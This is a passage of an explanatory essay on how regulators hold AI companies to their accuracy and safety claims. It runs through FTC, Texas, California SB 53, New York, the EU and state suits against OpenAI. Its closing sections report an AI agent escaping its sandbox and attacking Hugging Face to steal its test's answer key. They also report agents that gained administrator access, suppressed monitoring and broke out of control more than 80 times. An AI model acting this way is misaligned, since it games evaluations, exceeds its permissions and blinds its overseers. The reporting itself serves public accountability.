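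The last two figures measure different things, and the FTC's publicity confused them. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called 53% the accuracy rate and said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy also includes the human-written passages that the detector identifies correctly. If both figures come from one test, and half the passages in it were human-written, the detector must have recognised about 96% of those, because 53.2 and 95.8 average 74.5. Tossing a coin would have wrongly flagged about half of them. The 98% claim was badly wrong either way, but the difference matters to students who fear a false accusation.

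The complaint's single count alleges that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked support for it when the company made it. Because either allegation was enough, the FTC didn't have to establish how accurate the detector was on marketing copy, which is mostly what customers submitted. It only had to compare the claim with the evidence Workado had, and Workado had run no tests of its own.

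Workado dropped the claim around 21 June 2024. The FTC announced the settlement ten months later, took public comments until 2 June 2025, and issued the final order on 21 August 2025. That was 33 months after the earliest advertisements in the complaint and 14 months after the last.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making any claim about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes the claim. The evidence must come from tests or other work that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. It must also support the claim when considered alongside everything else that is known, so Workado couldn't rely on the academic result again and ignore the others.

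Workado must keep records much like those a critic of frontier benchmarks would ask for. It must document how it stopped training data from overlapping with test data and why the test data suits the product's expected uses. It must also keep any results that contradict its claims.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid nothing. A customer who had spent about $588 on a subscription for the full year was due an email but no refund. The FTC prescribed the email's wording, which includes the hope that customers will "use the tool as a guide to further improve your writing". Workado must send the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year and then annually for three more. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

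The public doesn't see Workado's evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the notice inviting comments, described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to one by title, a reference that may be left over from an earlier draft. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined. It replied that evidence can include independent testing but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct. Customers therefore still have to take any new accuracy figure from Workado on trust, though the company now has more to lose if the figure is false.

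### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

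Texas announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" but cited no test that contradicted them. Testing the claim properly would take about 300,000 summaries without a serious error, so Texas quite possibly never measured the error rate.

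The remedy avoids this difficulty by giving Pieces two options, described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a figure like this, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.

An explanation would let a hospital see, for example, whether "severe" covers a wrong dose and how many summaries the checkers reviewed. It wouldn't show whether they reviewed them well. An audit could show that, but the hospital would then depend on an auditor whom Pieces had chosen and presumably paid, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs. Explaining is also much cheaper than hiring an auditor, so I expect most companies would explain.

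Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) reports that Pieces must also give customers documentation of the software's known limitations and potential harmful uses, whichever option it chooses.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the agreement covered only how it reported that rate, whereas the state had discussed safety in its press release. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors by severity. The lack of a common system is a fair defence against the charge that the number was false, but also a good reason to make the company define the number, since a hospital can't otherwise know what the company is promising.

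Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review, but Pieces paid none. In *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Rangel (2024) expected the settlement's duties to run through 2029, with periodic state monitoring. Pieces said the attorney general's office could end them on request after one year.

### Weapons scanners and "zero bias"

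Two FTC cases from late 2024 involve claims closer to the safety claims AI developers make. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners meant to detect weapons as people walk through, and schools make up half its business. According to the FTC, the company advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

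The FTC's second count concerned outside testing. Evolv had promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), alleged that Evolv didn't disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. If Alder's developer had edited the Wexcombe Institute's report in the same way, its claim that "an independent laboratory also tested the model" would expose it to the same charge. NAD would have trouble uncovering this kind of conduct because it can't demand drafts and emails.

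The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) applies to all of Evolv's products and specifically covers claims about "testing, or the results of any testing". It also let some schools cancel contracts from April 2022 to June 2023. Schools that first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, or bought 15 or more, didn't qualify, presumably because they knew what they were buying. Evolv (2024) replied that the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC hadn't challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The order does let Evolv keep selling its scanners, but the complaint alleged that the scanners had missed weapons and that Evolv had exaggerated its claims.

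IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and claimed that it had "zero gender or racial bias". The company had submitted its algorithms for testing to NIST, the US standards agency. According to the FTC, the results on NIST's public website showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but in December 2023 it wasn't among NIST's top 100 for avoiding failed matches. It advertised training on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC's order became final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

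"Bias" can mean several things, and IntelliVision hadn't said which it meant. Ferguson argued in a separate statement that the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. By the same reasoning, a developer that called Alder 4 "our safest model yet" would need evidence for each thing a reasonable reader might take that to mean, such as that the model is less likely to help an attacker, to harm a vulnerable user or to act against instructions. One commissioner's statement isn't binding, but Ferguson now chairs the agency.

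### Which companies pay

In May 2026 the FTC announced a case against CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms allegedly told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC alleges that they had no such tool and were reselling email lists from data brokers. Under the proposed orders, CMG would pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each.

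DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the action it discusses as the FTC's thirteenth case since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the last eight cases involved claims made to other businesses. Holland & Knight counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the total depends a lot on which cases are included.

The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying CMG with the misleading marketing material. This could matter to AI developers, which often sell through other companies. If Alder's developer gave the maker of a homework tutor a brochure with a false accuracy figure, the FTC could pursue both companies.

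Cases about get-rich schemes have involved larger sums. Holland & Knight describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which allegedly misled entrepreneurs about earnings and refunds, and a $15.7 million judgment against FBA Machine, which allegedly guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software. The FTC suspended part of the FBA Machine judgment because the defendants couldn't pay. None of the recent cases in that review depended on whether an AI product was safe.

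The FTC's legal powers largely explain why one company paid nothing over scanners meant to protect schoolchildren while CMG paid $880,000 over email lists. In 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that when the agency goes straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, it can obtain only injunctions, which restrain ongoing or future conduct, and can't recover customers' money. To recover money in an ordinary deception case, DLA Piper explains, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in court. CMG's payment came from a settlement, which spared both sides that process. The FTC has a more direct route to money when a company breaks one of its rules, such as those on business opportunities and telemarketing.

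The commissioners disagreed even about the schools' right to cancel. Ferguson supported it but thought it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Holyoak (2024) objected in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that releasing schools from future payments amounted to a refund that Congress hadn't authorised.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek civil penalties for a first offence when a company misleads investors. Delphia and Global Predictions, the investment advisers that settled in March 2024, paid a combined $400,000. Holland & Knight reports that the SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit has made false claims about AI a priority, and that investors filed several class actions in 2026 accusing public companies of exaggerating their AI. The risk of penalties and lawsuits gives listed developers a reason to be careful. But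 securities law protects people who buy shares, and a false safety claim could endanger the public without affecting a share price.

### The order the FTC took back

An FTC order meant to last 20 years may be set aside early if policy changes. In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce large numbers of customer reviews. Rytr agreed to an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and on 22 December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside. The law blog Inside Privacy calls this the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

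The FTC concluded that the original complaint against Rytr hadn't described a violation, because it didn't allege either that Rytr itself wrote deceptive marketing or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers would use the tool to break the law. Unlike that case, which concerned what users might do with a product, the cases against Workado and Evolv concerned the sellers' claims about their own products. The FTC also finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out, so the reversal doesn't seem to threaten ordinary cases about false claims. It does show that a later, more sympathetic commission may reverse an order against a company.

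The FTC's proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026 shifts the focus from whether a product can do what its seller claims to whether its developer has secretly steered its answers. Inside Privacy (2026) lists the statement's examples, which include altering answers to advance an ideology, respond to political pressure or avoid liability under state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such changes.

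Holland & Knight notes that misrepresenting how likely errors are could still count as deception under the proposal. That would cover a claim like the one Pieces made. Developers could avoid trouble over steering by disclosing it prominently. A developer that makes its model give deliberately vague answers about dangerous viruses might be wise to say so, though most users probably expect some refusals. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal when Holland & Knight reviewed it on 19 August 2026.

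### Somebody else had already run the test

| Company and claim | Evidence against it | Time to order | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado: 98% accurate at detecting AI text | The model makers' own published tests | 33 months from the first advertisements | Evidence for future claims, notice to customers, no payment |
| Pieces: fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | No published test | Under 3 months from the launch of the state's wider enforcement initiative to the announcement | Explain the metric or hire an auditor, no payment |
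| Evolv: detects all weapons | A missed knife and other failures in schools | 25 months from the missed knife to the filing of the order | Evidence for future claims, some schools may cancel, no payment |
| IntelliVision: zero gender or racial bias | NIST's public test results | 13 months from the NIST ranking in the complaint | Reliable testing before future claims, no payment announced |
| CMG and partners: AI that listens for conversations | The alleged absence of any such tool | Orders proposed in May 2026 | $930,000 in total |

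The date a false claim first appeared isn't always known, so the times have different starting points and are only a rough guide to speed.

None of these companies develops frontier models, and none has resources close to those of OpenAI or Google, although Evolv is listed on the stock market and has scanners in thousands of places. Their claims, such as "zero" and "98%", were also specific enough to test. Unfortunately, this gives cautious marketing departments a reason to prefer phrases like "built with care", which can't be proved wrong.

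In its strongest cases, the FTC could also use existing evidence. The Norwegian students and NIST had each published their results, and schools had seen what the scanners missed. Texas had no such evidence to cite against Pieces and reached an agreement mainly about disclosure. An agency challenging the claim "we found no dangerous capability" would be closer to Texas's position, unless an outside evaluator had published a contrary finding or the developer's own files contained one. The FTC's power to demand those files would be especially useful against a large developer. The FTC has an open inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and states sued OpenAI in 2026, so enforcement may not stay limited to smaller companies.

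### Deterrence and delay

A company with only money in mind would make a false claim if the extra profit G exceeded the expected cost, which is the chance p of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss F. To deter it, the loss has to satisfy

F > G / p

If a false accuracy figure brings in $200,000 and has a 2% chance of leading to a case, the loss from a case would have to exceed $10 million to deter the claim. The $200,000 and the 2% are invented, but the real chance of a case is probably low. DLA Piper's thirteen cases span more than two years, while the British advertising regulator's software found about 16,000 different advertisements relating to AI in three months. Most of those may have been truthful, so this comparison understates the chance of a case for a false claim.

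For a first offence, F often includes no payment. It then consists of legal fees, bad publicity, years of paperwork and the risk of penalties for a second offence. A well-known developer with business customers might fear the publicity much more than a seller of $49 subscriptions would.

The cases offer little evidence about deterrence. Workado dropped its claim ten months before the FTC announced the settlement, which suggests that an investigation can stop a claim well before an order does, though the complaint doesn't give the company's reason. Kami Vision dropped its 99% accuracy claim for a fall detector in a NAD case that closed nine months after the Workado order. The earlier FTC cases evidently hadn't deterred every company from making such claims, but a company may drop one quickly once somebody asks for evidence.

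Customers don't necessarily stop using the company's product either. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools were keeping their scanners, although the publisher's investment affiliate held Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news. Schools may have kept them partly because they had already spent so much. NBC Chicago found that a district in Rockford, Illinois, had paid more than $2.5 million to install scanners in five high schools. The district's data showed that the scanners had detected five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over items like laptops.

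None of this shows how many false claims enforcement has deterred. A researcher could get a better idea by comparing the accuracy figures that similar companies advertised before and after the Workado order, to see whether the figures fell or were explained better.

The delay in enforcement is easier to judge. Workado had stopped selling its subscription a year before the final order, and it had until February 2026 to notify customers, some of whom had first paid in September 2023. At that pace, an order about a frontier model could easily come after the model was no longer available and do little for people who had relied on the original claim.

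An FTC order can still be useful after a model is no longer available if it also covers later models. Workado's order applies only to AI detectors, but Evolv's applies to any product the company sells. A frontier developer under an order that broad would need to have evidence ready for every safety claim about every new model, and the FTC could ask to see it even if nothing had gone wrong.

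## Are the largest AI developers legally bound by what they say about safety?

Until 2026, frontier developers in the United States mostly followed their own safety policies voluntarily. A company that broke its policy risked bad publicity, and perhaps a deception case like Workado's if the policy was likely to mislead customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bans some false statements about safety and requires large developers to follow the policies they publish.

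### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power a developer used.

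A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular outside assessment.

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

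When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must generally describe the kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, whereas the outside researchers who visited OpenAI in the summer of 2026 weren't free to tell them that.

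Developers also report to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, large developers normally send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

### False statements and honest mistakes

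SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

Neither ban is limited to advertisements or to statements aimed at consumers, so a false statement about catastrophic risk can violate SB 53 even if it wouldn't affect anyone's decision to buy. Bans this broad could face First Amendment objections when applied to an essay or a research paper rather than marketing.

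For the Alder developer, assuming it is large enough, the bans would work roughly as follows:

| Statement | Does SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|
| "Alder 4 scores 91% on a science benchmark" | Probably not, unless the developer uses the score to argue about catastrophic risk |
| "We found no dangerous capability" | Probably, since readers would take it to include weapons and cyberattacks |
| "We followed our safety framework before release" | Yes |
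| "Alder 4 is safe for teenagers" | No, though ordinary consumer law applies |

The Act excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the developer's staff tested Alder 4 for one afternoon and sincerely believed it had no dangerous capability. They acted in good faith, but a court could find the statement unreasonable. If they tested it for two months with outside help, and somebody later drew out a dangerous capability with a new technique, the developer would probably have a defence. Most real cases will fall between these two, and experts don't agree on how much testing is enough.

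The Act's good-faith exception covers only statements. It does not apply to the separate penalty for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A company that sincerely misread its policy might therefore avoid a penalty for saying it complied but still face one for not complying.

Penalties depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the Act but face no penalty under it. The Act has no rule for counting violations, which could greatly affect the total penalty if a company repeats a false sentence on a hundred web pages.

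### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees often know whether a test took place. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

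If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

These rules leave out many people. An engineer who maintains the test servers, or a marketing writer told to cut a caveat, may not count as responsible for managing safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation to the authorities. The special rules don't protect people for giving information to journalists.

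### Nobody has the job of checking

The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but no agency routinely checks whether a framework or a safety report is accurate. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' policies. She identifies three gaps in the current laws: no independent verification, weak minimum standards for frameworks, and no barrier to loosening them.

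A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act's wording apparently allows the change to take effect first, so a developer might relax a rule and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

Gallagher also doubts that the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation deters anyone, and notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

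According to Gallagher, the AI policy writer Dean Ball thinks the Act's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. This is a decent answer to the complaint about minimum standards, but not to the one about verification, since an inspector could check whether a company follows its own rules without the state writing those rules.

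SB 53 creates evidence that can be used later: dated promises, unredacted documents that the company must keep, and accounts from employees who can safely talk to the attorney general. The FTC had none of these when it began looking at Workado, though it did have the Norwegian students' results. Evidence in a company's files is useful only if someone asks for it.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter by requiring stronger security and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against the Act the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought such protections might be needed but would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Monitoring by the developer would leave logs for an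 investigator to read, but it isn't outside verification.

### Will developers simply say less?

Companies have a reason to promise less if they can be fined for breaking their promises, and Anthropic is the clearest example. It had made detailed commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

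The timing of the compliance framework suggests that liability influenced what Anthropic promised. The February change is weaker evidence of this, because the reasons given for it were commercial and would have applied without SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed to competitors who were "blazing ahead".

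SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, so they can't simply stay silent. Its good-faith exception also protects a careful company if a result it publishes later turns out to be wrong. Breaking Anthropic's voluntary policy may not violate SB 53, but falsely claiming to have followed it could, as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

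Readers would lose much more if developers cut the descriptions of failed safeguards from their system cards than if they stopped writing "built with care". SB 53 requires only summaries, so a cautious developer could legally cut much of that detail.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. According to Hochul's office, they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including making a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's Act, the law also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hochul's office.

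The European Union relies more on what developers tell regulators. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give it to the authorities on request, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

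These duties don't directly ban false claims in a launch post, which fall under EU consumer law. But a developer that reassures the public while giving the Commission test results that contradict its claims would create evidence against itself.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. It is unclear how far that exemption protects a company whose test affects somebody else's computers.

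### The first complaint under SB 53

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took this precaution because it couldn't rule it out.

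The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then broken the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent behavior such as acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards in place before release.

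OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the policy. In the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant to apply only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from substitute tests and the opinions of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

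OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to sabotage anything. The company also published its interpretation on the day of release. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the policy, and Gallagher reports that two other observers agreed with him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

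OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently in the system card. It couldn't be sure that the model had high cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on the substitute tests and concluded that the safeguards weren't required. In the same document, OpenAI reports that the US government's testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept without a better test, although it doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because human experts were involved in the testing.

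If the attorney general brought a case, the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI most against a charge of making a false statement, because good faith matters there. To rule on a charge of failing to follow the framework, a court would have to decide what the policy required.

No public penalty or ruling seems to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether it found no violation or never investigated.

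The Midas Project made further allegations in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which calls for rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project couldn't find those ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

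OpenAI again denied breaking the law, saying it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. It described that framework as the basis of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. This allegation should be easier to settle than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it mostly depends on whether the document requires ratings and whether they exist.

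### Florida's case against ChatGPT's marketing

Several states have sued OpenAI under older laws that are not specific to AI. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Its complaint concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product. It relies only on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in a Florida state court.

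| What OpenAI told the public, according to Florida | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | It gave instructions to children who were considering suicide, and minors became addicted to it |
| ChatGPT can reliably help with farming, business and health | It makes frequent errors, which the advertisements didn't mention |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI cut the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week |
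| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable" |

The allegation about children considering suicide comes from a summary by EPIC (2026), the privacy group that asked the FTC for independent testing in the Workado case. The allegation about GPT-4o appears in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Florida says the model needed months of testing, OpenAI rushed to launch it a day before a Google release, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. These claims should be fairly easy to prove or disprove, because emails and test logs would show when testing began and who objected.

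Florida's evidence on reliability is weaker. The state cites an international study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers on world events. The study tested several chatbots, only on questions about the news, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT keeps a farm's records. Florida also quotes bizarre claims from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, but a few examples don't establish an error rate. OpenAI could argue that the line about experts in your pocket is puffery. Florida could reply that "Ph.D. level" suggests the company had measured ChatGPT against a standard.

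The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in the case. Four allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, and a fifth alleges fraudulent misrepresentation. The rest are two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). It also wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

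Only some of these counts depend on what OpenAI said. Florida could lose on deception and still win on negligence if it proved that OpenAI released a dangerous product carelessly.

At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California filed its case in November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The states also say the chatbot pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No court has yet tested the states' allegations.

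### The Hugging Face incident

California's lawsuit arose from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing risky cyber activity, and it believed the test environment was cut off from the internet.

The agent escaped through a software vulnerability and spent days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in search of the answer key to its own test. A letter to Altman from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions". According to the letter, OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys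 general based their account on public reporting, not their own investigation.

If the agent had succeeded without being noticed, OpenAI might have recorded an excellent score on a test whose answers the agent had stolen. The break-in was still good evidence of the agent's hacking ability.

The incident also raised a question under SB 53, which requires frameworks to cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at the "Critical" level, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI about this, the company didn't answer directly but called the incident "unprecedented". In August OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger controls.

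### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. The subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that, by Bonta's account, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Against the assurances, California sets these allegations:

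- About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.
- OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- In June its models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.
- Its agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
- In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

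Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". These are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some may have been minor. But the figure is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so readers of the company's own posts would have underestimated the number of incidents.

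California asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

### Why California relies on older law

News reports describe two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. They don't mention a separate claim under SB 53. The $2,500 penalty also comes from the Unfair Competition Law. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

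The older law has three advantages for California. It has no good-faith exception, so the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It also isn't limited to catastrophic risk. This matters because the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, and lawyers could dispute whether statements about the security of a test concern catastrophic risk. Finally, the older law lets a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 itself provides only a financial penalty for a false statement.

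Penalties of $2,500 for each of 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Courts can count far more violations than that in one case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

The older law is also limited because its rules on misleading statements apply to commercial speech, and OpenAI could argue that a blog post about testing is research or public debate. California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* in 2002, after Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The court held by four votes to three that these could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to help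 sell its products. A statement about how OpenAI tests its models looks quite similar. The Nike case settled before any court decided whether the company's statements were true.

If California wins without relying on SB 53, other developers will learn that general consumer law covers claims about testing, but not what counts as a "reasonable" safety statement under SB 53.

### OpenAI's defence

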